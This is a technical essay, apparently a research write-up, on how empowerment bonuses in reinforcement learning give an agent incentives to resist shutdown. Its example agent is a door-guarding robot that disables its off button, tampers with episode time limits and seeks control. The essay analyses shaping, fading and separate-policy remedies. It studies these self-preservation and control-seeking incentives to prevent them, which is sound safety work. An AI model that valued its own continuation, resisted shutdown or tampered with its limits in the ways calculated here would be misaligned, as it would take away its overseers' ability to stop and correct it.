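Even if β is so small that the bonus only breaks ties, the robot can still have an incentive to resist shutdown after it finishes a job. At that point it earns no more task reward whether it complies or not, so the two options tie. If resisting loses no reward, any positive β makes staying on optimal. At β = 0.000001, for example, staying on is worth 0.0002 and shutting down is worth 0.

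*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley with the same feature. Thornley's agent can press its own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone, in which case someone presses it with some probability. Under his conditions, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed. One condition is that the agent doesn't care which of these actions it takes, apart from their effects, so it has no separate reason to avoid interfering with the button. The theorem applies however slight the preference is, and a tiny β is enough to create one in a robot that would otherwise be indifferent.

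An experiment with a different bonus shows something similar in trained agents. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar states in video games. Once an agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often interacted with dangerous objects, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states stayed unfamiliar because they are hard to reach. An empowerment bonus wouldn't reward novelty, but the experiment supports the general point that a bonus can dominate an agent's behavior when the agent can't find more task reward.

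When resisting does have a cost, a small enough weight is safe, and designers can sometimes work out how small. Leibfried and colleagues use the fact that one-step empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions. An idle robot that faces a certain penalty of c for resisting will therefore comply, wherever it is, if

β < c(1 − γ) / log₂(number of actions)

The robot has sixteen actions if we count each combination of move and dial setting, so with c = 1 and γ = 0.99 any weight below 0.0025 is safe, both at the panel and on the open floor. This bound applies only to a robot with no task left, because one that is still needed at the door has an ordinary instrumental reason to stay on.

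The safe weight shrinks as the agent becomes more versatile. An agent that types a twenty-character command at each step, using a set of 64 characters, could have up to 120 bits of one-step empowerment, so its weight would have to be below about 0.00008. A lookahead of k multiplies the upper limit on empowerment by k, so a sixteen-action robot with a lookahead of 50 would need a weight below 0.00005. At such weights, the bonus for the agent's entire future adds up to less than one penalty for resisting, and it is unclear whether such a small bonus would still help the agent learn its task.

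A trained agent might also fail to learn to respond to a very small bonus. If the task reward varies a lot between attempts, the agent may need an enormous amount of experience to learn that staying on is worth 0.0002 more. This makes small weights safer in practice than the tie-breaking argument implies, but I wouldn't rely on this because the protection comes from the agent learning badly.

Even with a small, fixed β, the bonus's effective weight may grow during training. Burda and colleagues divided their bonus by a running estimate of how much its total varied, which keeps it on a similar scale from game to game. If designers did the same with empowerment, the weight would change whenever the estimate did. A fall in the estimate from 20 to 2 would make each bit of empowerment worth ten times as much task reward.

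### Tuning the weight during training

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a weighted sum of task reward and intrinsic reward as a common approach, and designers usually pick the weight that gives the best task score. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that, across 61 Atari games, an agent with a fixed-weight novelty bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring one trained on the task reward alone. When they tried several weights on a subset of the games, no single weight helped consistently. In the James Bond game, which researchers consider easy to explore, a heavily weighted bonus did better than a lightly weighted one.

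Their alternative adjusts the balance automatically. It trains one policy on the mixed reward and another on the task reward alone. The method gives the task more weight when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, and gives the bonus more weight when the mixed policy earns more. The resulting agent had a 65% chance of outscoring one trained on task reward alone, and a 59% chance of outscoring one whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games the weight shifted towards the task over time, but in some the agent needed more exploration near the end.

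The method is meant to find a policy that earns as much task reward as the best task-only policy and, within that limit, as much bonus as possible. If it did this exactly with an empowerment bonus, it would solve some of the robot's problems. The robot would lock the door at once, without fetching the tool first, because delay reduces the discounted task reward. It would also accept shutdown after the job if the task reward included any penalty for resisting.

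But if resisting carries no penalty, it earns the same task reward as complying, and the bonus again determines which the robot does. While the robot is still needed at the door, the best task-only policy already avoids shutdown, so the constraint would require the mixed policy to do as well. Chen and colleagues designed the method to protect the task score, not people's ability to stop the agent. In practice it protects the score only approximately, and their first results with another kind of bonus were less consistent.

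*ICPO* (2025) trains language models with an intrinsic reward based on the model's own preferences among its candidate answers. It limits this reward more directly, capping it in proportion to the size of the task reward. An empowerment bonus with such a cap would be zero whenever the task reward was zero, so an idle robot would gain nothing by staying on. A robot at the door would still receive the bonus, which would strengthen the ordinary incentive to keep working, much as multiplying the two rewards does. The cap is the same whether the task reward is positive or negative, so a penalty for resisting would also allow the robot some of the bonus on the same step.

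Other researchers keep the bonus out of the task reward so they can change its influence at any time. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that with an ordinary added bonus, designers must choose the weight before learning starts, and the agent's value estimates retain old bonuses. Their agent learns separate values for the task and for exploration and combines them only when it chooses an action. Designers could do the same with empowerment and set its weight to zero when someone orders a shutdown, although the robot would still have a reason to prevent the order.

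*Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) applies empowerment only when the agent chooses an action, because an agent takes time to learn a policy that reflects a bonus in its reward. In plain best-of-N sampling, an agent draws N candidate actions from its trained policy and takes the one with the highest score. If the idle robot's policy is equally likely to comply or resist, and the robot picks the most empowering of four candidates, it resists 94% of the time. If training on the task has left the policy with only a 1% chance of resisting, the robot resists 4% of the time. The outcome therefore depends on what the policy learned from the task. Kobayashi tested the paper's method on toy problems, looking at how it balanced exploring with earning reward.

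Designers can also reduce the weight to zero on a schedule, though this leaves open what the agent retains from training with the bonus. Garg and colleagues found that such a schedule gave better results than a constant weight, and Leibfried and colleagues called these schedules the most promising direction for further work. Both groups aimed to improve task performance.

### The discount factor and the time limit

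The episode length is a third horizon for an agent with an empowerment bonus, along with the discount factor and the lookahead. It limits how many bonuses the agent can still collect.

Without a time limit, the bonuses from all future steps add up to 10 steps' worth at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, and the threshold β* for resisting shutdown falls in the same proportion. If the episode ends after T more steps, (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) replaces 1/(1 − γ), and the threshold becomes

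β* = c(1 − γ) / [E(1 − γᵀ)]

For an idle robot with 2 bits of empowerment and a penalty of 1 for resisting, the thresholds are:

| Discount factor γ | 10 steps left | 100 steps left | 1,000 steps left | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.077 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.052 | 0.0079 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.050 | 0.0053 | 0.00079 | 0.0005 |

The incentive to resist shutdown depends mostly on the shorter of two horizons: the number of steps left in the episode and the horizon set by the discount factor γ. With ten steps left, a robot has little to gain by resisting even if γ is high, and with γ = 0.9, extending the episode from 100 steps to 1,000 makes almost no difference. A weight of 0.01 would be safe at γ = 0.9 with any episode length, but at γ = 0.99 it would be safe only near the end of an episode. Raising γ to help an agent plan a longer task therefore also lowers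 the weight at which it resists shutdown, so designers may need to reduce β to keep it below that threshold.

The robot must not be able to change the time limit. At γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, extending an episode from 10 remaining steps to 100 is worth about 10.8 to the robot, so it has a reason to tamper with the limit.

Designers can give the bonus its own discount factor. Burda and colleagues learned separate values for the task reward and the novelty bonus, and got their best results in *Montezuma's Revenge* with discount factors of 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the bonus. Raising the bonus's factor to 0.999 made performance worse. For the idle robot, which incurs the penalty at once and collects the bonuses later, the threshold β* depends only on the bonus's discount factor. Lowering that factor from 0.999 to 0.99 would therefore raise the threshold tenfold, from 0.0005 to 0.005, without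 shortening the robot's horizon for its task. This precaution is easy to take, and at least in that game it didn't hurt performance.

Designers can also discount the task reward but not the intrinsic reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains language models with a discounted reward for correct answers and an undiscounted reward for correct formatting, which the paper classes as intrinsic. This seems harmless for formatting, but an undiscounted empowerment bonus would be worth βET over T steps. In a 1,000-step episode, the robot would therefore resist at β = 0.0005 even if it heavily discounted its task reward.

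Burda and colleagues also let the novelty bonus carry over from one episode to the next. They argued that an agent that loses all future bonuses when a game ends may become too cautious. With an empowerment bonus, the same change would remove the reason to stall, because the robot could lock the door and go on collecting bonuses in the next episode. It would also remove the reason to resist a shutdown that only ends the episode, provided the next starting point offers as much control as the robot has now. If it offers more, the robot has a reason to end the episode early. The change wouldn't help with a shutdown that the robot expects to be permanent.

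All these totals assume that the agent collects the bonus again at every step. Garg and colleagues' bonus depends instead on the highest empowerment anywhere along the agent's path, including past steps. An idle robot that has already been to the panel can't raise that maximum by staying on, so in principle it gains nothing by resisting shutdown. A robot that has only been on the open floor could still gain 2β by staying on long enough to reach the panel, but only once, however long it stayed there. Garg and colleagues didn't test this design with an off switch.

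### The lookahead

With a longer lookahead, the possibility of interruption reduces the robot's calculated empowerment more. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of switching the robot off at each step, whatever the robot does. Over k steps, the chance that the robot's actions still determine the outcome is 0.99ᵏ. If we hold the number of possible outcomes fixed, the possibility of shutdown reduces the robot's empowerment by 1% at k = 1 and by about 39% at k = 50.

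On the robot's floor, a longer lookahead also brings more outcomes within reach. From the centre, the robot can reach four cells in one move and all 25 in fifty, so its empowerment without the button rises from 2 bits at k = 1 to 4.64 bits at k = 50. The button reduces this by 0.02 bits at k = 1 and by 1.83 bits at k = 50.

From these figures, a short lookahead looks like a good safeguard. But they leave out the later bonuses that a permanent shutdown would take away, and the discount factor determines how much those are worth. For an idle robot that can disable the button once at a cost of 1, the optimal policy does so above these weights:

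| Discount factor γ | Lookahead k = 1 | Lookahead k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0031 |
| 0.999 | 0.00055 | 0.00023 |

At γ = 0.9, shortening the lookahead from 50 to 1 raises the threshold weight elevenfold. At γ = 0.999, it raises it only 2.4-fold, and even a robot with a one-step lookahead disables the button at a weight of 0.00055. A designer who wants the robot to seek only short-term control has to shorten the discount horizon as well as the lookahead.

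An agent that adds up one-step empowerment over time is already looking far ahead. Compare a cell on the open floor with a junction whose four exits all drop into the same sealed pit. Both have 2 bits of one-step empowerment, so with k = 1 they earn the same immediate bonus. But at γ = 0.99, the discounted bonuses total 200β from the open floor and only 2β from the junction. Leibfried and colleagues used a lookahead of one for this reason. Their grid maps showed that summed one-step empowerment already favours states from which the agent can reach many others, without the need to plan whole sequences of actions.

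A one-step lookahead therefore doesn't stop the robot from acting against a distant shutdown. If someone has scheduled a shutdown for 50 steps from now, the robot's empowerment stays at 2 bits until almost the last moment. But at γ = 0.99, the bonuses it would lose afterwards are worth 121β today, so with β = 0.1 it would give up to 12 units of reward to cancel the shutdown. At γ = 0.9, it would give up only about 0.01 units.

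Garg and colleagues set the lookahead with a second discount factor, which their estimator uses to sample future states. They used 0.99, which gives an average lookahead of 99 steps. With a 1% chance of interruption per step, the agent would be switched off in about half of those sampled futures. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would be switched off in about 91% of them. Designers who use such an estimator have two discount factors to check, one inside the bonus and one applied to it.

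## Bonus designs that leave the best policy unchanged

An ordinary empowerment bonus pays the robot again at every step, which is why a small weight can outweigh a penalty for resisting shutdown. Designers can instead pay for changes in control. If they choose the payments correctly, the bonus adds up to the same total whatever the robot does. (The robot calculations below are again original, not published results.)

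Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this method, potential-based shaping, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They wanted to explain why extra rewards often backfire. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a bicycle-riding robot that earned reward for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

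To prevent this, designers give each state a number, its potential Φ, and pay the agent

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

at each step, on top of the task reward. Over three steps, starting in state s₀, the discounted payments are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After N steps it is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). In a run that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change the state it starts from, so the bonuses lower the value of every available action by the same amount, and the best action stays the same. The middle terms cancel along every path, so this also holds when the world is random.

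Ng and colleagues also proved that if a bonus for moving between states doesn't have this form, it makes the agent's best policy suboptimal for the task in at least one combination of environment and task reward. Designers who know more about their environment may still be able to use another kind of bonus without changing the best policy.

### The shutdown choice again

With Φ = βE, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the idle robot on the open floor, where E is 2 bits, has a potential of 0.2. If it accepts shutdown, its potential drops to 0, so it receives a bonus of −0.2 and nothing afterwards. If it resists forever, it receives 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.002 at every step, for a discounted total that is also −0.2. In general, both choices yield −βE.

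The robot's choice now depends on the penalty for resisting. With the ordinary bonus, the robot gained 19 by resisting, even after a penalty of 1. With the shaped bonus, it loses 1 by resisting, and a penalty of just 0.01 would be enough to make it comply, at any β. If resisting carries no penalty, the two choices tie, as they would without a bonus.

The incentive to stand at the control panel disappears in the same way. The robot gets a bonus of 0.196 for stepping onto the panel from an open cell, then −0.004 for each step it stays there and −0.202 when it leaves. Its total bonus is −0.2 whether it stays on the floor, stays at the panel or goes back and forth. The incentives to fetch an unneeded tool and to disable the off button also disappear, provided the potential depends on whether the robot has the tool or whether the button is broken.

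The discount factor in the formula has to match the one the agent applies to the bonus. If the designers leave γ out and use Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), the robot loses nothing by standing still but still loses 0.2 by shutting down, so it again has a reason to resist shutdown. If they use 0.9 in the formula and the robot uses 0.99, it loses 2 in total by staying on and would give up as much as 1.8 in reward to be switched off.

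### When the episode ends

Most training runs do end, and the term γᴺΦ(s_N) then remains in the return. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can change which policy is best. In its example, the agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

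When empowerment is the potential, the leftover term rewards the robot for ending the episode in a state of high control. Suppose the idle robot has ten steps left when someone orders it to stop. Complying yields −0.2, but resisting until time runs out yields −0.02, because the potential of the robot's last state is never subtracted. The robot therefore gains 0.18 by resisting. With 100 steps left, it gains 0.07. The leftover term gives the robot less reason to resist when more time is left, whereas the ordinary bonus gives it more.

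Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if a time limit cut it short. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. The last step then cancels the bonus the robot has accumulated, so the robot gains nothing by resisting.

Grześ had earlier proposed a fix that looks easier, cancelling the bonus term on the final step, but it doesn't work because the agent can still gain from differences between the states just before the end. The robot would lose nothing by being switched off, but would lose 0.2 by staying on. Its best policy would be to walk to the panel, collect the bonus for its new control and get itself switched off before losing that bonus again.

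### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Potential-based shaping requires designers to turn their bonus into a potential, but many of the bonuses in use are complicated learned quantities. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to use such a bonus as it is. The method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), adds the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts its whole discounted total.

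If the robot receives a bonus of 0.2 on each of the first nine steps of a ten-step episode, the deduction on the tenth is 1.89. This is slightly more than the 1.8 it received, because a late deduction counts for less than an early bonus.

When a bonus is nearly always positive and is followed by one large deduction, an agent that is still learning may conclude that the places it reaches late in an episode are bad, when they are often good. So the researchers also tested a normalised version, which first subtracts the average bonus.

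One test was DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a corner, with a reward only for arriving. The bonus was for novelty and shrank with each visit to the same position. In some settings it paid the agent to dawdle before finishing, much as an empowerment bonus pays the robot to stall. The later paper by Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues added versions that take back each payment after a fixed delay instead of waiting for the end. In the setting where the ordinary bonus distorted the best policy most often, the results were:

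| Bonus | Training steps needed | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | never learned | 635 |
| Ordinary | 6.1 million | 62 |
| Taken back at the end | never learned | 635 |
| Taken back at the end, normalised | 1.3 million | 51 |
| Taken back after ten steps, normalised | 1.2 million | 38 |
| Taken back after one step, normalised | 1.7 million | 38 |

So the agent needed some bonus to learn the task, and it learned faster and finished sooner when the bonus couldn't change the best policy. The theorem doesn't help if learning goes wrong, as the failure of the unnormalised version shows. In the mildest setting, agents finished in 36 or 37 steps on average whether they had no bonus, the ordinary bonus or either version of PBIM. The published spread is across 16 parallel copies of the environment, so it doesn't show how much separate training runs would differ.

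In the other test, Cliff Walking, the agent had to cross a short grid without stepping off a cliff along the bottom edge. A simple learner managed this easily without a bonus. In the first paper, agents with an ordinary novelty bonus or unnormalised PBIM didn't reach the goal, while agents with normalised PBIM did as well as those with no bonus. In the second paper, the agent with the ordinary bonus reached the goal but took around 4,000 episodes to score as well as the others, compared with about 500 for the agent with no bonus. The agent with normalised PBIM learned much faster than the one with the ordinary bonus, though its final policies weren't optimal in every run. These results are encouraging about distraction, but they come from small worlds with novelty bonuses and no off switch.

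### Does a fixed empowerment value qualify?

Forbes and colleagues exclude most empowerment bonuses from their guarantee. Their proof assumes that the bonus at one step doesn't depend on what the agent does later in the episode. They give empowerment as the main example of a bonus that violates this assumption, because it scores a state partly by future actions.

That seems too broad, because the future actions in the definition of E(s) are hypothetical, so the robot at the panel scores 4 bits whatever it does next. If the designers compute E for every state in advance and store the results in a table, the bonus depends only on the robot's current state, which its past actions have already determined. The assumption and the proof therefore both hold.

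The exclusion is right, however, for a bonus that measures how much information the agent's own policy sends over the next several steps, because changing what the agent would do later changes the score it gets now. It is also right for any estimator that uses the actions the agent actually took.

With a fixed table, designers don't need PBIM. They can use the table as the potential in the 1999 formula, which, unlike PBIM, also covers runs without an end. Under PBIM, if an idle robot can postpone the end of the episode indefinitely, the deduction never comes, and resisting shutdown is worth 20 again. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds whether or not the potential is correct, so errors in the estimated empowerment can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

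Taking the bonus back after one step is nearly the same as using it as a potential, so those DoorKey runs are the closest published evidence on how an empowerment table might perform when used for shaping. Agents in those runs ended up taking close to the shortest route, but they learned somewhat more slowly than agents whose bonus was taken back after ten steps. Without normalisation, the one-step agents failed to learn the task in one of the three settings.

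### Long episodes and the action-dependent method

PBIM's deduction grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If the robot collects a bonus of 0.2 a step for 999 steps at γ = 0.99, it collects about 200 in total, but the deduction on the last step has to be about 459,000 to cancel the bonus after discounting. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes are long. Agents with PBIM never scored a point. Deducting the bonus after a short delay worked better, but still did significantly worse than an ordinary novelty bonus with no deduction.

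Their replacement adjusts the bonus separately for each action. The agent learns separate estimates of how much task reward and how much bonus each action will bring. If an action is worse for the task but the bonus would make it look better overall, the method reduces the bonus until the action no longer looks better. If an action is among the best for the task but earns too little bonus, the method increases it.

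In its ideal form, with perfect estimates, this method gives sensible results for the idle robot at β = 0.1. When resisting carries a penalty of 1, it is the worse choice for the task, and the method subtracts just over 19 from the bonus for resisting, which is exactly what the robot stood to gain. When resisting has no penalty, the two choices tie on the task, and the method gives the robot 20 for complying so that they tie overall. Designers would otherwise have to calculate this compensation for shutdown by hand.

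The method doesn't need episodes that end, and it puts no condition on the bonus, so it covers even the kinds of empowerment that PBIM can't handle. However, the proof assumes that training has converged, that the agent wouldn't settle on a policy when a small change to it would be preferable, and that the value estimates are good. The last assumption is the weakest for shutdown, because a robot that has rarely been switched off in training may estimate the value of either choice poorly, and the method would then correct the bonus by the wrong amount.

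All the versions they tested in *Montezuma's Revenge* scored higher on average than the unmodified bonus. They report a statistically significant advantage only for one version, which started from the unmodified bonus and phased the adjustments in gradually, so that agent had no protection early in training.

### When the task reward makes a bonus redundant

Sometimes the safest design is to leave the bonus out. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) studied when agents do just as well without it. They trained agents with six kinds of neural network, five of them with memory, and added one of two novelty bonuses or none. In one game, the agent had to find an invisible path by trial and error and remember it, because each step off the path sent it back to the start.

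When the only reward was for reaching the end, a bonus helped some networks a good deal, raising RetNet's success rate from 16% to 56%. But when the designers rewarded each step of progress along the path, RetNet reached 75% without a bonus and only 61% with the same one. Three of the other four networks with memory also did worse with it. The second bonus, which was given less often, did less harm and raised one network's success rate from 67% to 82%.

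Frequent reward alone didn't make the bonus redundant. When the researchers paid small rewards about as often for re-entering familiar squares, success without a bonus fell to 7% or less, and the bonus was useful again. They conclude that a bonus becomes redundant when the task reward directly teaches what the agent has to remember. Neither bonus made much difference in another game, where the agent had to repeat a dictated sequence backwards and had nothing to explore.

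Nobody has repeated this with empowerment, but it suggests that designers who can reward task progress directly should test whether the agent learns that way before adding an empowerment bonus.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged also leaves that policy's flaws unchanged. The robot that is still needed at the door earns 100 in task reward by staying on. Shaping subtracts the same amount from complying and from resisting, so the robot resists just as it would without a bonus. The designers have avoided adding a second reason to resist, but they still have to deal with the one the task reward creates.

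The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that hasn't found the best policy. Malegaonkar and colleagues showed how far such an agent can fall short. They gave the agent a small penalty for each step off the invisible path. A perfect agent never leaves the path, so the penalty did not change the best policy. But without a bonus, all six networks ended with a success rate of zero. The agents had learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe.

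With empowerment, the gap could favour control-seeking. PBIM deducts the bonus late, which makes it hard for an agent to discover that the bonus is worthless in the long run. Forbes and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the agent follows the bonus and explores in the meantime. But if training stops too early, the agent may still be seeking control. Shaping with a potential has a milder version of this problem. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Wiewiora that such shaping is equivalent to choosing the agent's starting value estimates. In effect, the agent begins by assuming that states with more control are worth more, and experience has to correct this. I expect the correction to be slowest for events that are rare in training, which may well include shutdown.

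In principle, the guarantee still holds when empowerment estimates change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the potential may change over time. But the potential subtracted when the robot leaves a state must equal the potential added when it arrived. Suppose the network's estimate for the panel is 4 bits when the robot arrives, and an update lowers it to 3 before the robot leaves. At β = 0.1, the robot keeps about 0.1 of bonus that should have been subtracted. When the network learns from the robot's experience, the robot's behaviour can influence these updates, so the leftover bonus can affect which policy is best. Freezing the estimates during each episode avoids this.

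The main drawback is that the bonus no longer makes the agent careful. With an ordinary bonus, an idle robot that could earn 0.1 by taking a shortcut into a pit stayed out of it at any β above 0.0005. With potential-based shaping, the robot takes the shortcut at every β, because it eventually loses the same 0.2 whether or not it falls in. The immediate loss may deter the robot early in training, but it doesn't change the optimal policy. Likewise, in the double-tunnel experiment, an optimal agent with a shaped bonus would have picked whichever tunnel brought the task reward sooner.

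Shaping therefore suits designers who want empowerment only as a help to learning, not as a safeguard against irreversible mistakes.

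## What remains in the agent's behaviour when the bonus is removed

Designers who want the bonus only as a help to learning can also take it away once it has done its work. They can do this in four ways:

- They stop training and deploy the network as it is.
- They drop the bonus and go on training the same network on the task reward alone.
- They reduce the weight β to zero gradually while the agent trains.
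- They train a separate policy for the task, which never receives the bonus.

How much control-seeking survives depends on which of these they choose. (The robot calculations below are again original, not published results.)

### Deploying the network as it is

If training has stopped, removing the bonus doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Training uses the reward to adjust the network's weights. Once deployed, the network chooses actions from those weights and the current state, which doesn't require calculating a reward. A robot that learned to resist shutdown at β = 0.1 will resist just as often after its designers delete the bonus from their code, whether or not that habit counts as a goal.

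The exception is an agent that calculates empowerment while it acts. The simulated agents that built islands in the lava chose every action this way, so deleting the calculation would change their behaviour at once.

An experiment with a language model shows that a training aid can still affect an agent's behaviour after it is removed. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, trained a small language model to carry out school science experiments in a text-based world. Their method, EMPO², gave the agent a novelty bonus and, in some attempts, tips it had written for itself after earlier failures. Some training updates treated actions the agent had taken with the tips as if it had taken them without. At test time, the agent averaged 75.9 without tips on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 33.2 for an agent trained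 with a standard method. Liu and colleagues designed those updates to make the effect of the tips last, so an ordinary bonus may have a weaker effect once it is removed.

Liu and colleagues compared several sizes of novelty bonus on one task, mixing paints into a new colour. Halving the bonus made learning smoother but slower, and doubling it made learning slightly unstable. Agents trained with any of the bonuses reached similar final scores, while an agent with no bonus levelled off lower. Liu and colleagues call this last case "complete removal", but that agent trained without the bonus from the start, so the comparison doesn't show what an agent keeps after losing a bonus it trained with.

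Agents with similar task scores can also respond differently to shutdown. At β = 0.1, the robot watches its door just as it would without the bonus, but it resists being switched off afterwards.

### Unlearning the habit

Suppose the robot has finished its watch and, because it trained with the bonus, resists 99% of orders to stop. The designers now drop the bonus and keep training on the task reward. Many training methods make an action more likely when it earns more than the alternative. For a choice between complying and resisting, the average push towards complying is

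f × c × p(1 − p)

Here f is the share of training episodes in which someone gives the order, c is the task reward the robot loses by resisting, and p is its current probability of complying. (The push is the rate at which the expected reward rises with the log-odds of complying.)

If the robot gets the same task reward whether it resists or obeys, c is zero and training doesn't push it to change. It could train for another million episodes and still resist 99% of orders, because removing the bonus ends the gain from resisting without adding a penalty.

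Suppose resisting has a penalty of 1, the learning rate is 1, and someone gives the shutdown order in every episode. The robot then needs about 110 average updates before it complies half the time. If the order comes in only one episode in a thousand, it needs about 110,000. A robot that starts out resisting 99.9% of orders needs about 1,000 updates even if it gets the order in every episode, because it rarely tries complying. If the designers leave shutdown orders out of the further training, a penalty of any size has no effect.

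The robot should unlearn its resistance if resisting the order reliably loses it task reward, if it often receives the order during further training, and if it still sometimes complies. It also needs enough further training, and some learning methods need a lot.

A robot that learns values, for instance, has to correct its old estimates before it changes its behaviour. At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it has learned to value staying on at 20. Without the bonus, each idle step earns nothing, but the robot still values that step partly by its estimate for the next one, which is also out of date, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate shrinks by only 0.1% per step. It takes about 3,000 idle steps to fall far enough that the penalty outweighs it. At γ = 0.999, the estimate starts at 200 and takes about 53,000 steps.

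The robot also has a separate estimate for resisting, which it updates only when it gets an order. If that estimate is still 19 when the value of idling has fallen to zero, the robot has to refuse 29 more orders before complying looks better. Without a penalty, both estimates shrink towards zero from above, so resisting always looks slightly better than complying.

In practice, a tie may not preserve the habit perfectly. The same network also handles other situations, and training on those could shift the robot's response to shutdown in either direction. Some algorithms also reward varied actions with an entropy bonus, which pushes a tied choice towards 50–50. But some of them, such as soft actor-critic, also count the entropy of future actions in the return. This could give the robot a new reason to resist shutdown, because it can collect more of that bonus by staying on.

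Other habits differ in how much task reward they lose. Standing at the control panel instead of the door loses 1 per step, so further training pushes strongly against it. Fetching an unneeded tool before a ten-step task loses only about 0.044, and fetching it afterwards loses nothing. Further training can therefore restore the task score while the robot still gathers tools when it has no task to do and avoids the off switch. If the robot is still needed at the door, further training strengthens its resistance to being switched off, since staying on earns it 100 in task reward.

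### Fading the bonus during training

Reducing the bonus gradually still rewards the robot for resisting shutdown during most of the reduction. If β falls linearly from 0.1 to zero, it stays above the robot's shutdown threshold of 0.005 for 95% of the schedule. The designers then have to train for longer at a weight of zero, and the robot unlearns the habit of resisting only under the same conditions as if they had removed the bonus all at once.

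*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) proves that once a bonus has faded to zero, any fixed policy earns the same return under the altered reward as under the true one, but adds that this happens "without erasing the earlier training path". Any further training therefore starts from what the network learned with the bonus. Potential-based shaping avoids part of this problem because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged throughout.

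Forbes and colleagues trained agents to play *Montezuma's Revenge* with a novelty bonus whose weight gradually shrank to zero by halfway through training. The agents scored well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. Agents that received an adjusted bonus until the end of training finished with significantly higher scores.

So an agent's behaviour can change a lot when a bonus fades, and habits that depend on the bonus may not last. But Forbes and colleagues measured only the game score. A robot could become worse at its job and still avoid the off switch, particularly if it was rarely ordered to stop in the second half of training. Garg and colleagues got better task results from fading the bonus than from keeping its weight constant, so the damage in *Montezuma's Revenge* isn't inevitable.

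The fade that Forbes and colleagues used is a modified form of policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes the original. Like Morere and Ramos's agent, the PIES agent learns separate values for the task reward and the extra reward, called advice, and combines them only when it acts. The weight on the advice falls to zero during training.

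In a test of bad advice, an agent in a four-cell grid received a reward for moving away from the goal. On average over 50 runs, it still learned the best route. Helpful advice sped up learning on a larger grid and in a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart.

This separation would remove most of what the robot has to unlearn. Each time it refuses an order, its task values record the penalty of 1, even while the bonus is still making it refuse. Once the weight on the bonus falls below 5% of its starting value, complying has the higher total value and the robot starts to comply. If refusing has no penalty, the task values of refusing and complying are equal, and no leftover bonus favours refusing. The guarantee doesn't extend to a single network trained on R + βE with a shrinking β, because the bonus has already altered that network's only set of values.

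The designers still have to choose how fast to fade the bonus. Behboudian and colleagues tried several speeds in the four-cell grid and found that the best speed for bad advice was ten times the best speed for good advice. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises the fixed schedule because an agent may follow bad advice for too long or good advice too briefly, and the designers may not know in advance which kind they have.

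### Training a separate policy for the task

Designers can also use the bonus only to collect experience. In *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained one policy on the task reward plus a novelty bonus and recorded everything it did. They then trained a second policy from scratch on the recordings, using only the task reward.

They tried this with two simulated robots that earned a reward only for reaching a goal:

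| Success rate after training | Four-legged robot | HalfCheetah, a running robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with the bonus | 18% | 37% |
| Separate task policy | 48% | 98% |

On average, the success rate rose from 27.5% to 73%. Each policy for the four-legged robot had a standard error of about 16 points, so its improvement is uncertain. The gap for the running robot is more convincing, although the policy trained with the bonus had a standard error of 26 points. The underlying method never reached the goal when it had no bonus at any stage.

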